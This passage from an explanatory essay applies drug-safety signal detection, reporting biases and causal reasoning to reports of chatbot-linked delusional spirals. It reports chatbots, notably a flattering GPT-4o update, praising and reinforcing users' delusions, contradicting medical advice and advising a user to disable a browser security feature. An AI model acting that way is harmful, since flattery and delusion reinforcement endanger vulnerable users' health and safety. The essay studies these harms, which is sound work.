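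The same problem affects any feature that people had to bring up themselves. Morrin and colleagues warn that a report's failure to mention an outcome is not evidence that the outcome didn't happen. Their raters kept "not mentioned" separate from "explicitly absent", but the published percentages count only what was present. For example, recovery appears in 8 reports and continuing symptoms in 30, but about 147 reports don't clearly state either outcome, so these figures don't show that only 4% of people recovered. Lost sleep appears in only 15.7% of reports, but the relatives' form had no question about sleep.

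Better forms would solve much of this. The question on isolation let relatives distinguish "Not at all" from "I don't know", but the list of harms had only boxes to tick. An empty box beside "Arrest" could mean that there was no arrest or that the relative had not heard of one. The researchers could not ask which, because they had no contact details.

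## When a set of reports becomes a signal

Drug regulators investigate a signal before anyone has proved that the product caused the harm. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences, an advisory body, defines a signal as information that suggests a possible causal link between a product and an event. The link, or something about it, must be new, and someone must judge it likely enough to be worth checking.

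A signal can therefore concern a harm that is already known, if reports describe a more severe form of it. In 2016, drug-safety reviewers raised a signal about hormonal contraceptives because women were describing a complete loss of libido, although almost all of these drugs already carried a warning about reduced libido. Similarly, OpenAI knew before 2025 that its models could flatter people, but reports of users who had stopped sleeping because of imaginary discoveries would still have been a signal.

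A single account of a delusional spiral is usually an anecdote, but several similar accounts, or one exceptionally well-documented account, can be a signal. Many signals turn out to be false alarms. To prove that the product caused the harm, investigators have to rule out the other likely explanations, and to calculate how often it occurs, they need to know how many people used the product.

A signal doesn't need statistics either. The first replies to Etienne Brisson's questionnaires, most of them serious, would have given a company ample reason to search its own records for more cases.

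### Comparing reports with other reports

A regulator that receives tens of thousands of reports a year also needs a way to find the unusual ones. It usually doesn't know how many people took each drug, so it compares the reports with each other. This is called disproportionality analysis, and its simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). To calculate it, an analyst sorts every report in the database by whether it concerns a given drug and whether it mentions a given reaction.

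Suppose a group has collected 800 reports about chatbots. Of the 200 about one model version, 40 mention delusions. Of the 600 about all other versions, 30 do.

| | Mentions delusions | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| This version | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
| All other versions | c = 30 | d = 570 | 600 |

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (40/200) / (30/600) = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

Delusions make up 20% of the reports about this version and 5% of the reports about the others. At the others' rate, about 10 of this version's 200 reports would mention delusions, but 40 do. The ratio of the two percentages (the PRR) is 4, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 6.2, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. This version would easily meet a common screening rule, which flags any pair with a PRR of at least 2 and at least three reports, provided that a statistical test also makes chance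 unlikely.

But the PRR does not mean that people who use this version are four times as likely to become delusional. If 10 million people used it and only 1 million used the others, there would be 4 reports of delusions per million users of this version and 30 per million users of the rest, so this version could be safer despite its high PRR.

The PRR also depends on complaints unrelated to delusions. If the company had prevented 100 of the 160 other complaints about this version by fixing a billing fault, delusions would make up 40 of the remaining 100 reports and the PRR would be 8, even though no more people had been harmed. If a version doubled every kind of complaint, the PRR would not change. A newspaper article about delusions could also raise the PRR by prompting more people to report them.

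The choice of comparison reports is a particular problem for support groups. Delusions appeared in 55.1% of the Human Line Project's coded reports. If the same share of reports about older models mentioned delusions, the PRR for a new model would be only about 1.8 even if every report about it mentioned them. A group that people join because of delusions therefore can't use this method on its own files to detect a rise in delusions. It would have to pool its reports with a larger collection that includes unrelated complaints, such as wrong dates or duplicate charges.

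### What patients add to doctors' reports

The Yellow Card scheme began accepting patients' reports in 2005, which let researchers compare them directly with those of health professionals. *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Avery, Anderson and colleagues, 2011) examined all the reports the scheme received in the next two years: 5,180 from patients and 20,949 from professionals.

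Patients and professionals mostly reported different things. Of about 41,000 distinct drug-reaction pairs, only 10.6% appeared in both sets of reports. About 58% of reports in each set included a reaction the regulator classed as serious, but professionals were more likely to report a death, a hospital stay or a threat to life. Patients wrote a median of 45 words, compared with 15 for professionals, and 34% of patients described an emotional effect, compared with 7% of professionals. Patients also took longer to report, with a median of 104 days compared with 28, though most of their reports lacked the dates needed to calculate this.

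Avery and colleagues then ran a disproportionality analysis. The professionals' reports produced 1,939 statistical signals and the patients' reports 649. About 15% of the signals in each set concerned reactions not listed in the drug's official product information. Combining the reports produced 508 signals that neither set had produced alone, but 186 of the professionals' signals disappeared. Signals can disappear because new reports change the comparison. If patients report headaches with many different drugs, a drug that doctors had linked to headaches will stand out less.

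A statistical signal is only an unusual proportion, so the 508 signals can't all be counted as discoveries. The signals that regulators chose to investigate are better evidence. In 2010 the MHRA, which runs the Yellow Card scheme, investigated 277 signals. Patients had contributed reports to 53 of them, and in 15 a patient's report was the index case, the one that drew attention to the problem.

In 2016 staff from the World Health Organization's monitoring centre in Uppsala and its Dutch counterpart reviewed 212 drug-reaction pairs for which patients had submitted more than half of the reports in VigiBase, the WHO's global database. The drugs' leaflets already described 116 of the reactions adequately, and most of the others did not qualify as signals. But the review led to eight signals, five of them about reactions that the product information did not list.

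One of the five linked levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, to panic attacks. Trembling, sweating and a racing heart were known signs of too high a dose, but neither the patients nor their doctors had realised that these could amount to panic attacks, so they missed the chance to lower the dose. The reviewers saw the connection by reading what the patients had written, and could easily have missed it if they had counted each symptom separately.

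*The value of patient reporting to the pharmacovigilance system* (Inácio, Cavaco and Airaksinen, 2016) reviewed 34 studies and reached a similar view. Eleven of them supported the claim that patients identify new reactions. Patients contributed, for example, to the signal for shock-like sensations, called "brain zaps" in withdrawal forums, reported with a common class of antidepressants. But most of what patients report confirms what regulators already know. Patients are also badly placed to report some harms, such as an abnormal blood result.

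Most of this evidence is European (30 of the 34 studies), and Inácio and colleagues found little research on possible drawbacks, such as mistaken symptoms or the cost of handling the reports. Still, patients have clearly produced some signals that doctors missed. The system they reported to also had doctors' reports for comparison and trained staff to read both, whereas chatbot users have no comparison reports and no trained staff to read theirs.

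### Why scraped posts did badly

People complain about medicines online far more often than they fill in official forms, so regulators and drug companies hoped software could find signals in those posts. WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017, tested the idea on a large scale. Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) describe the main result in *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*. They ran the PRR and related methods on 4.3 million Twitter and Facebook posts from a three-year period and on VigiBase, then checked how well each source picked out 200 signals already known to be valid.

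Caster and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a real signal above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twitter and Facebook scored between 0.47 and 0.53, about the same as guessing, and VigiBase scored between 0.64 and 0.69. At best, social media gave early warning of 31 of the 200 signals (16%), while even VigiBase gave early warning of only 66 (33%). Caster and colleagues advised against mining social media posts at the expense of other safety work.

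The same project also built a phone app that let patients and professionals send reports to regulators in Britain, the Netherlands and Croatia. According to WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report*, reports sent through the app did contribute to validated signals, and their clinical quality was close to that of reports sent in the usual ways. Someone who opens a reporting app expects to name a drug and describe a reaction, while someone complaining on Twitter may not do either clearly.

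Researchers who favour social media have a fair objection to the WEB-RADR result. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Golder, O'Connor and colleagues, 2024) points out that WEB-RADR's software mainly matched words in posts to a fixed list of terms. Such a list will miss many ordinary descriptions, such as a patient's remark that her pills have turned her into a zombie. The paper reviews 60 studies that compared social media with another source. Social media contained new or unexpected reactions in 24 of them and revealed reactions earlier in 9.

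Those counts probably make social media look like a better source than it is. Only 13 of the 60 studies tried to separate people's own experiences from other mentions of a side effect. Some reactions also counted as new only because the researchers compared them with a database last updated in 2015. Today's language models would correctly interpret the zombie remark, which removes much of the objection to scraping, but they can't recover a dose or date that the patient never mentioned.

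### Why an organised group might do better

A forum for people with one illness is a better source than Twitter, because most of the people there have the illness and many take the same few drugs. *Automated gathering of real-world data from online patient forums can complement pharmacovigilance* (Dirkson, Verberne and colleagues, 2022) analysed a forum for people with a rare cancer of the digestive tract. The relative frequency of many side effects differed markedly between the forum and the trials that had supported the drugs' approval. This suggests which side effects matter most to patients who live with them, though it doesn't show which source was right about frequency.

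Forums have not been consistently better at producing signals. In WEB-RADR's comparison, patient forums picked up more of the known pairs than Twitter and Facebook did, but picked them up later than VigiBase did. A French project searched 22 medical forums and checked more than 5,000 posts by hand. *Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums*, one of the project's papers, found that forum descriptions were less informative than those in the national database but included more unexpected reactions.

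An organised group can also ask questions. If someone posts that ChatGPT destroyed her husband, a program that collects posts can't determine whether she is joking, or whether her sister has described the same man in another thread. A Human Line Project moderator on a video call can find out in a minute, then ask which chatbot he used, when he stopped sleeping and whether anyone saved the conversations. People may also be more open with a group. *Sample Bias in Web-Based Patient-Generated Health Data of Dutch Patients* cites evidence that patients are more likely to share information with fellow patients than with their doctors.

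The case for organised groups is still partly an inference, because Inácio and colleagues excluded studies of patients who reported to patient organisations. Their favourable findings therefore concern individuals who wrote to a regulator. A group can obtain fuller accounts than a regulator's form or a scraper can, but those accounts are less independent.

### What the public records of AI harm contain

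No official system collects reports of chatbot harms the way VigiBase does for drug reactions. The nearest equivalents are public databases of AI incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) combined two of them, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and found 499 incidents involving AI that generates text, images, sound or video.

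Most of the people harmed in these incidents had not been using the AI. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents, many involving deepfakes. Impersonation or identity theft was the most common harm, with 108 cases. The coders recorded emotional distress in 5 incidents, loss of life in 5, and self-harm, addiction and over-reliance in 1 each. Someone relying on these figures would conclude that chatbots rarely hurt the people who talk to them.

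But the two databases define an incident as a single event, and the AIAAIC definition refers to a disruption, loss or crisis that becomes public. Three months of nightly conversation don't fit that description unless they end in a death or a lawsuit. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues warn that harms that build up slowly are unlikely to appear in the databases, that sensational topics may be over-reported, and that the records generally can't establish causes.

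Their coding rules were better suited to studying which kinds of harm occur than to counting victims. When an outcome was unknown, the coders assumed the worst. In one case, a chatbot had persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as though the decision was wrong and the user had suffered greatly. They also recorded at most two harms per incident, so if a man lost his sanity, his job and his marriage, the data would omit one of those harms.

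Complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, come from the affected people themselves. The seven it received about delusional breakdowns would have been enough to justify a closer look. The FTC also receives ordinary complaints about the same companies, which could provide the comparison that a support group lacks.

The count of seven is a poor measure of how common the problem is, since few people in a psychiatric emergency would think of writing to a trade regulator. Even a dedicated reporting scheme can be little known. In a 2009 poll of 2,028 British adults commissioned by Avery and colleagues, only 8.5% had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, more than three years after it opened to patients.

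*Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and June 2025. A language model sorted the problems people described into seven categories and matched human coders 87% of the time on a test sample. Most complaints were about reliability, such as false answers and inconsistent performance, while 6.39% were about safety.

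They also tested whether each chatbot had the same mix of complaints, which amounts to a disproportionality analysis. They used a standardised residual, which is about zero if a chatbot receives its expected share of a type of complaint and is unlikely to exceed 2 by chance. ChatGPT's residual for safety complaints was 9.74, while those of the other six chatbots were all negative.

This is a signal in the loose sense that it gives a reason to look at ChatGPT, but it has the same weaknesses as the PRR. Claude's users complained disproportionately about security and resilience, especially unstable service, and many such complaints make safety a smaller share of the total even if users are no safer. The safety category is also very broad, and covers complaints from a user who compared an update to watching a friend being lobotomised and from another whom ChatGPT had advised to switch off a browser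 security feature across a whole website.

For affected communities, the most serious limitation is that the analysis treats ChatGPT as one product from 2022 to 2025. Pooling two and a half years of complaints would hide the effects of the short-lived April 2025 update and of any later version that was worse than the one before it.

### What a useful chatbot report would contain

A report can help find a faulty version only if someone can connect the report to that version. Other details help investigators judge whether the chatbot played a part and whether two reports describe the same person. A good form would ask for the following.

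| Information | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The reporter's relationship to the user | A wife and her husband know different things |
| The app, the type of account and the model, if known | Companies give the same model different instructions in different products |
| Dates and times of important conversations | The company can look up which version was running |
| Memory setting, saved memories and any custom instructions | These can change how the chatbot replies |
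| When heavy use began, when trouble began, and hours of use per day | The trouble may have come first |
| The chat log, including what came before the worst replies | It records what the chatbot and the user actually wrote |
| Lost sleep, hospital stays, lost work and other events, each with "yes", "no" and "don't know" | Other people can confirm many of these, and an empty box is ambiguous |
| Earlier illness, medicines, drug use and recent upheavals | Any of them might explain the harm |
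| What happened when the user stopped, changed chatbot or started again | Improvement or relapse is a clue to the cause |
| Where the reporter first heard of this kind of harm | Publicity can prompt reports and shape them |
| Contact details, and any other place where the person has reported | Investigators can fill gaps and remove duplicates |

The date of a conversation is more reliable than the user's belief about which version they used, because OpenAI may have switched the conversation to another model. But even an exact time isn't always enough, because two people who open ChatGPT on the same afternoon during an A/B test may get different versions. The user would then have to let the company check their account's records.

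Even a few duplicate reports can distort the evidence about a chatbot. One man's crisis could produce a report form from him, another from his sister, an FTC complaint, a newspaper article and an entry in an incident database. If an analyst counted these as five cases, they alone would exceed the common screening rule's minimum of three.

Few people who have just left a psychiatric ward will complete a form this long. A group could begin by asking which chatbot the person used, when they used it, what happened, and whether someone may call them. Once a second or third account looked similar, the group could ask for the chat log and the remaining details.

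## Who reports, who stays silent and what distorts the accounts

Even a well-designed form records only what people choose to send in. Those who report differ from those who don't, and memory, publicity, other people's stories and money can all change what they write. Some of these influences exaggerate a harm and others hide it, so an analyst can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed percentage from every count.

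### Self-selection

People are most likely to report a chatbot harm if they suffered badly, blame the chatbot and know where to complain. This self-selection makes the harm look more severe, and more closely tied to the chatbot, than it is among users in general.

Who reports also affects who seems to be at risk. In the Human Line Project's coded reports, Morrin and colleagues found that 69% of the people affected lived in North America and 68% had used ChatGPT. The first figure may reflect the fact that the group that collected the forms is Canadian. The second could mean that ChatGPT is more dangerous than its rivals, or only that it is the most popular chatbot. Twelve of the 95 people who reported for themselves were under 18, compared with one of the 90 whom others described. Someone who read only relatives' reports would have concluded that the problem rarely affects teenagers.

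The remedy is to look for people who did not volunteer, as the Morgellons investigators did by searching medical records. Hospitals could ask every patient admitted with a first psychosis about chatbot use, whether or not the patient or family suspects a link.

### The dead, the ashamed and the still deluded

Support groups' records undercount harms and miss many of the worst cases because some affected people never report. A group records a death only if someone else knew about the chatbot and found the group's reporting form. People who still believe what the chatbot told them don't think they have anything to report.

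Some people know what happened but are too ashamed to describe it. The Hustle reports that Etienne Brisson's uncle, whose crisis led to the Human Line Project, is recovering but still deeply ashamed. Brisson thinks it helps members to meet others who are clearly neither crazy nor stupid. If he is right, a support group may hear accounts that regulators would not.

Some people try to report and fail. Morrin and colleagues had to discard 31% of the first-hand forms but only 10% of the second-hand ones. Some of the discarded first-hand forms may have come from people who were too unwell to explain themselves.

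Coroners could look for chatbot use after a suicide, as they already look for drugs and alcohol. A group could also invite people to report again six months later, since some who deny any harm today will have changed their minds by then.

### Memory

After a crisis, people look for its cause, and they may remember events in an order that fits the cause they have found. This usually makes the link with the product seem stronger, because they remember problems that began before they used it as having started afterwards.

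Nick Andrews and colleagues documented the effect in *Recall bias, MMR, and autism* (2002). They compared parents of autistic children who had lost skills and were diagnosed either before or after the publicity about a supposed link with the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Parents in the later group were more likely to recall that the trouble began shortly after the vaccination. They may have been sincere, since few parents write down when a toddler stops talking.

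A chatbot user who has read about the flattering GPT-4o update may date the start of his troubles to April 2025 because of what he read. Messages to friends, bank statements and work emails carry dates that don't depend on his memory. An interviewer can also question the user and a relative separately, before they have agreed on when things happened.

### Publicity and Eltroxin

Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity or lawsuits, without a matching rise in harm. The standard example is Eltroxin, a brand of the thyroid hormone levothyroxine. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline moved production to Germany and changed the inert ingredients. The tablets looked different, but the hormone was the same. About 70,000 New Zealanders needed the hormone, and the government funded no other brand.

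New Zealand's monitoring centre had received 14 reports about Eltroxin in 30 years. In the 18 months after the change it received more than 1,400, about 2,000 times the earlier yearly rate. By July 2008 there were 294 reports, 251 of them received after the press began covering the story that June. Monthly reports peaked at 492 in September. The authorities then announced alternative brands, and reports fell to 177 in October and 21 in November.

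Reports were also more common where local newspapers covered the story heavily. Three regions with heavy coverage had 22% of the population and 41% of the reports, while Auckland, where coverage was lighter, had 31% of the population and 16% of the reports. The three regions produced about 3.6 times as many reports per head as Auckland.

In *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported*, Faasse, Gamble and colleagues compared reports from the month before and the month after each of three television stories. The median number of daily reports rose from 0 to 13.5 after the first story, from 6 to 18.5 after the second, and from 12 to 15.5 after the third, though the last difference could be due to chance. Television had a similar effect ten years later, when patients complained about a new brand of the antidepressant venlafaxine. According to *Health Scares*, television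 coverage raised the reporting rate by more than 210% compared with print coverage.

Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018), in *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, interpret the Eltroxin figures differently. In their view, the 14 reports in 30 years were misleadingly low because people normally report only a small fraction of drug reactions, and the media coverage may have brought the count closer to the truth.

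Both readings fit the rise, because a count of reports depends on two things at once:

reports = people harmed × share of them who report

Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people every month and 2% of them report it, so the company or regulator receives 20 reports. A newspaper then describes the harm, and the share who report rises to 6%. Reports triple to 60 a month, although the chatbot still harms 1,000 people. If the company had meanwhile halved the number of people harmed to 500, there would be 30 reports, and the product would look worse than before the fix.

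Severe outcomes offer a partial check on whether publicity alone explains a rise in reports, because the share reported cannot exceed 100%. If families were already reporting 40% of hospital admissions, publicity could multiply those reports by 2.5 at most, so a tripling would require either more admissions or admissions that people wrongly blamed on the chatbot. Wrong blame is a serious problem with common complaints such as tiredness, because publicity can prompt reports from people whom the product never harmed.

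### Levothyrox in France

France had a larger version of the same dispute. In March 2017 Merck replaced the lactose in its levothyroxine tablet, Levothyrox, with mannitol and citric acid. The French medicines regulator, ANSM, had asked for a formula that would keep the dose steadier during storage. More than 2 million people took the drug, and until October no other levothyroxine tablet was on sale in France.

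Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, a pharmacists' newspaper, reported that complaints surged from 16 August, the day *Le Parisien* published an article about the tablets. ANSM had 5,000 by the end of the month. ANSM's *Enquête officielle LEVOTHYROX* (2017) reports that regional centres had received 14,633 by mid-September, but staff had managed to enter only about a third of them in the national database. ANSM's *Enquête officielle (3ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX* (2018) reports that the database held 31,411 reports by April 2018, equal to about 1.4% of the patients exposed. The investigators thought under-reporting, normally a large problem, was much smaller in this case.

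The large number of Levothyrox reports also made other drugs harder to monitor. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* cites a review of 1,544 reports that patients sent to the centre in Nice in 2017, 1,372 of them about Levothyrox. An analyst who compared any other drug with the rest of that collection would mostly have been comparing it with Levothyrox.

The share of serious cases fell as the total grew. Deaths, hospital stays, disabilities, birth defects and threats to life made up 339 of the 12,248 reports that staff entered from mid-September to November, but only 185 of the 14,101 they entered over the next four and a half months. Publicity may have prompted more people with milder complaints to report. But the centres had also prioritised serious cases when they fell behind, which would produce the same pattern.

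Publicity in August can't explain all the reports, because they began rising earlier. Merck's monthly count of adverse effects rose from 52 in January to 1,303 in June and 5,471 in July (one report can list several effects). Patients most often dated their first symptoms to June or July. Rivière (2018) argued in *New LEVOTHYROX FORMULA* that these dates weaken the case for the nocebo effect, which is when expecting harm causes real symptoms. The argument is reasonable, but most patients supplied the dates after August, when they knew that their tablets had changed in the spring. A patient's petition against the new formula had also been circulating since June.

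Blood tests are better evidence. Doctors check a levothyroxine dose by measuring TSH, a hormone that rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone and falls when it has too much. Polard, Oger and Bellissant (2018), in *Enquête officielle (2ème présentation) LEVOTHYROX*, found 1,745 reports with usable TSH results. In 23% of them the patient now had too little thyroid hormone, and in 10% too much. The other 67% of reports had normal results but described much the same symptoms.

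The new tablet may not have caused every imbalance in that third. *Hypothyroidism* describes a Dutch study in which about 20% of previously stable patients had TSH out of range more than six weeks later, although they had stayed on the same brand and dose. Among patients who switched to other brands at an equal dose, 24% to 63% showed signs of taking too much. Another study of brand switches found no change in TSH, so the effect probably depends on the brands.

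Merck had tested the new formula against the old one in healthy volunteers, and the two gave nearly the same exposure on average. But when researchers looked at the volunteers individually, more than half fell outside the permitted range. Concordet, Gandia and colleagues (2019), in *Authors’ Reply to Coste et al*, wrote that they aimed to challenge the use of averages to decide whether patients can safely switch, and that they had not analysed the reported symptoms. Their objection is sound, but a volunteer's blood level also varies between two doses of the same tablet, so the individual results don't prove that the formulas acted differently.

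Events in Israel make a real difference more plausible, because no campaign had taught health professionals there to suspect Eltroxin. Its makers changed the composition there in February 2011, and health professionals began hearing complaints, mostly of hormonal imbalance. According to *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, they did not know that the formula had changed, so they did not blame the tablets.

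Some French patients probably did need a new dose, and publicity probably explains much of the total number of reports. Neither explanation accounts well for the many people who felt ill with normal TSH, and some of them may have been right to blame the tablets, for a reason nobody has found. ANSM's investigators had 31,411 reports and concluded that even a very large number could not advance their investigation.

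### Stories that grow alike

People who compare notes borrow from one another, so their accounts can look more consistent than if each person had written alone. An investigator may then count ten versions of one story as ten independent observations.

The Eltroxin reports show this. After the first television story, reports of the symptoms it mentioned rose more than reports overall. After the second, only reports of the symptoms named on television rose significantly. Viewers may have recognised a problem they already had or begun to notice ordinary aches, and Faasse and colleagues could not tell these apart from counts alone.

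Sometimes the same case is recorded twice. Merck's Levothyrox files included five reports of deaths that staff had found on social media or in the press, and two of them concerned the same patient.

A support group for chatbot users can limit distortion by asking each newcomer to write an account before joining and storing it unchanged. Researchers can then compare accounts from before and after a major news story. Stored conversations also help, because members may have taught each other to talk about "recursion" and "spirals", but they could not have put those words into messages that ChatGPT wrote before the members met.

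### Money and lawsuits

In medicine, the best-studied financial interest is industry funding, which tends to keep patient groups quiet. In *Industry funding of patient and health consumer organisations* (2020), Alice Fabbri and colleagues reviewed studies of this funding. The share of groups that took money from drug or device companies ranged from 20% to 83% across the studies, and only 27% of the funded groups disclosed it on their websites. In the four studies that examined the groups' positions, funded groups generally supported their sponsors' interests.

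The highest figure comes from *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations*, a 2017 survey of 104 large American patient organisations by Matthew McCoy and colleagues. At least 39% of them also had a current or former industry executive on the board. Companies may choose to fund groups that already agree with them, so such studies can't show that the money changed the groups' views. Either way, a regulator that consults only well-funded patient groups is likely to hear too little about harm.

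For chatbots, the money around affected users mostly comes from lawsuits, which instead encourage claims of harm. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his uncle's crisis was "this is the next mass tort", meaning a wave of injury claims against one industry. He has paid for the Human Line Project himself but will need other income eventually. His contact with Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project led to lawsuits against OpenAI, including one by Allan Brooks, who is the Human Line Project's first employee.

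California Insider's *Suicides and Delusions* reports that the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven such suits on 6 November 2025. The plaintiffs want damages and product changes, including safety warnings. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that other lawyers have since begun advertising for clients in chatbot cases. One advertisement, by Waite (2026) for the website Top Class Actions, carries a notice that the lawyers paid to take part.

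Advertising, like a newspaper story, can increase the number of reports. A lawsuit can also affect their content, because a plaintiff has reason to stress what the chatbot did and to say less about an earlier illness or a failing marriage. It can affect how cases are labelled, too. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) groups all seven suits as "AI delusional disorder cases", although four of them concern suicides. A researcher counting delusions would need to check each case before using that label.

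Researchers have interests as well. OpenAI and Google helped fund a Stanford study of 19 users' conversations, according to The Hustle, and the Human Line Project helped carry it out. The King's College London study also has authors with ties to OpenAI and the Human Line Project, but Morrin and colleagues state that OpenAI had no role in it and that the group received no fee. These statements are useful, but it would be better if a team with neither connection coded the same forms again.

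Companies defending lawsuits have the largest sums at stake and hold most of the records. In its November 2025 reply to the Raine family's lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine had misused ChatGPT, that he had thought about suicide before he used it, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if all of this is true, it does not settle how the other messages affected him. A company can select passages from a conversation as easily as a plaintiff can, so a court or researcher needs the whole log.

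A regulator may also have its own decisions to defend. ANSM had requested the new Levothyrox formula it later investigated, and France's health minister called the tablets "without danger" on 31 August 2017, weeks before the investigation's first results. ANSM did publish evidence that some patients' hormone levels had gone wrong after they switched to the new formula.

An account's date is often the best evidence that a later interest, such as a lawsuit, did not distort it. Brooks complained to OpenAI's support staff months before he sued, and his conversations with ChatGPT are older still. His lawsuit could have influenced how he tells the story now, but not what he and ChatGPT wrote in May 2025.

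### Whether a failure exists and how common it is

Self-selection and silence barely weaken the claim that a failure exists. If 20 people give sound, independent accounts of the same failure, it doesn't matter that they were unusually angry or that 1,000 others kept quiet. Stimulated reporting doesn't weaken the claim either when the people it brings in did experience the failure. It becomes a serious problem when the complaint, such as headaches or tiredness, is so common that many people could blame the product by mistake.

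Reshaped memories, borrowed stories and financial interests are more serious distortions, because they can make unrelated troubles look like one failure. Evidence from before these influences began is therefore valuable even when there is little of it. In March 2025, for example, Sam Altman received emails from people who were delighted with ChatGPT, had no lawyer and had not read about "AI psychosis", yet described the same revelations that families would later report with alarm. The emails can't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, but they make it very unlikely that the press or a support group invented the pattern.

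All six biases make claims about frequency less reliable, and they don't cancel out in any predictable way. The Human Line Project's tally of 15 suicides could be too low because most bereaved families have never heard of the group, or too high because some of the dead would have killed themselves anyway. Claims about change over time have the same problem. If the group receives twice as many reports next year, the chatbots may have become worse, or more people may have seen a lawyer's advertisement.

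## Deciding whether the product caused the harm

Twenty reliable accounts of ChatGPT praising users' delusions would show that it does so, but not that it made anyone ill. To show that, an investigator has to compare what happened to a user with what would have happened without the chatbot, which nobody can observe.

A product causes a harm if the person would otherwise have stayed well. Triggering is a special case of causing, in which the product sets off an illness in someone who was already susceptible and might later have fallen ill from something else. A product worsens a harm if it makes an existing problem more severe or longer. It merely accompanies the harm if events would have taken the same course without it.

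A company can't dismiss a case just by showing that the user was vulnerable. If a product triggers a man's first manic episode at 26 instead of 40, he loses 14 years of good health. A product can also do serious harm by making an existing illness worse. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose mania they attribute to drugs. His chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions, and it contradicted medical advice. If such replies keep a patient away from treatment, the chatbot has harmed him even if drugs caused his illness.

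### How drug investigators look for a cause

Investigators first check the timing, because a drug can't cause a rash that appeared before the first dose. They then ask whether the symptom went away when the patient stopped the drug and came back when the patient restarted it. They also look for a believable way the drug could have produced the harm, but this is weaker evidence because it's easy to think of one for almost any harm.

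Dose is more informative, because a real effect usually grows with the amount taken. Epocrates' *Statin labels may overstate many side-effect risks, major meta-analysis suggests* (2026) summarises an analysis of 19 double-blind trials, with 123,940 participants, of statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs. Researchers checked 66 harms listed on the drugs' labels. Apart from muscle problems and diabetes, which earlier work had already linked to statins, only four were significantly more common with a statin than with a placebo. One of the four, abnormal liver tests, was even more common with more intensive treatment.

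That analysis relied mainly on the comparison with placebo. Without that comparison, 66 harms looked like side effects because people taking statins had suffered them.

### Statins and the nocebo effect

Many people stop taking statins because of muscle aches or tiredness, and some find that their symptoms disappear when they stop and return when they restart. Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial*, tested whether this pattern proves that the drug causes the symptoms. Their SAMSON trial recruited 60 people who had stopped taking statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting.

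Each participant received 12 bottles in random order, one for each month of a year. Four contained a statin, four contained identical placebo tablets and four were empty. Neither the participants nor the staff treating them knew which tablets were which. Every day the participants scored their symptoms on a phone app, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst imaginable.

The average score was 8.0 in the months without tablets, 15.4 in the placebo months and 16.3 in the statin months. From these averages the researchers calculated a nocebo ratio, the share of the extra symptoms on statins that also appeared on placebo:

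nocebo ratio = (placebo − no tablet) / (statin − no tablet) = (15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms came from taking a tablet, whatever was in it. Participants stopped early because they could not bear the symptoms in 46 of 213 statin months and 38 of 221 placebo months. Relief after stopping was just as misleading, since symptom scores fell by more than half within three days on 50% of occasions with the statin and 60% with the placebo.

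The participants did feel worse when they took their tablets, but they were wrong about the cause. Six months after the trial, half of them were taking statins again.

SAMSON was small, and its average could hide a few people who do react to the drug. The researchers had planned to calculate a ratio for each person, but some people's scores barely differed between taking a statin and taking no tablet, which made the individual ratios useless. Some participants still learned a good deal from their raw scores. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes two who had symptoms all year whatever they took, and two whose old side effects never came back.

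Stopping and restarting is therefore poor evidence when people know what they are taking. The same caution applies to a chatbot user who feels better after deleting the app, since he may also have started sleeping again and talking to his family. However, the nocebo effect is unlikely to explain delusional spirals. Expecting harm can make someone anxious or tired, but the delighted users who wrote to Sam Altman in March 2025 did not expect harm.

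### Two vaccine scares

In a 1998 paper in *The Lancet*, Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel disease and developmental problems. For eight of them, parents or a doctor had linked the start of the behavioural problems to the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine. Children have their first MMR dose early in their second year, and parents often notice the first signs of autism at about the same age, so many families will see those signs soon after the vaccination even if the vaccine doesn't cause autism. Nick Andrews and colleagues found that publicity also led parents to remember the gap as shorter than it was.

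The journalist Brian Deer later revealed that a lawyer preparing a case against vaccine makers had been paying Wakefield, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. This discredited Wakefield but could not show that the parents were wrong. Testing their claim required comparing vaccinated children with unvaccinated ones. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. Vaccinated children were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). Some parents had argued that the vaccine triggers autism only in susceptible children, so the researchers also looked at children with an autistic sibling and again found no increase.

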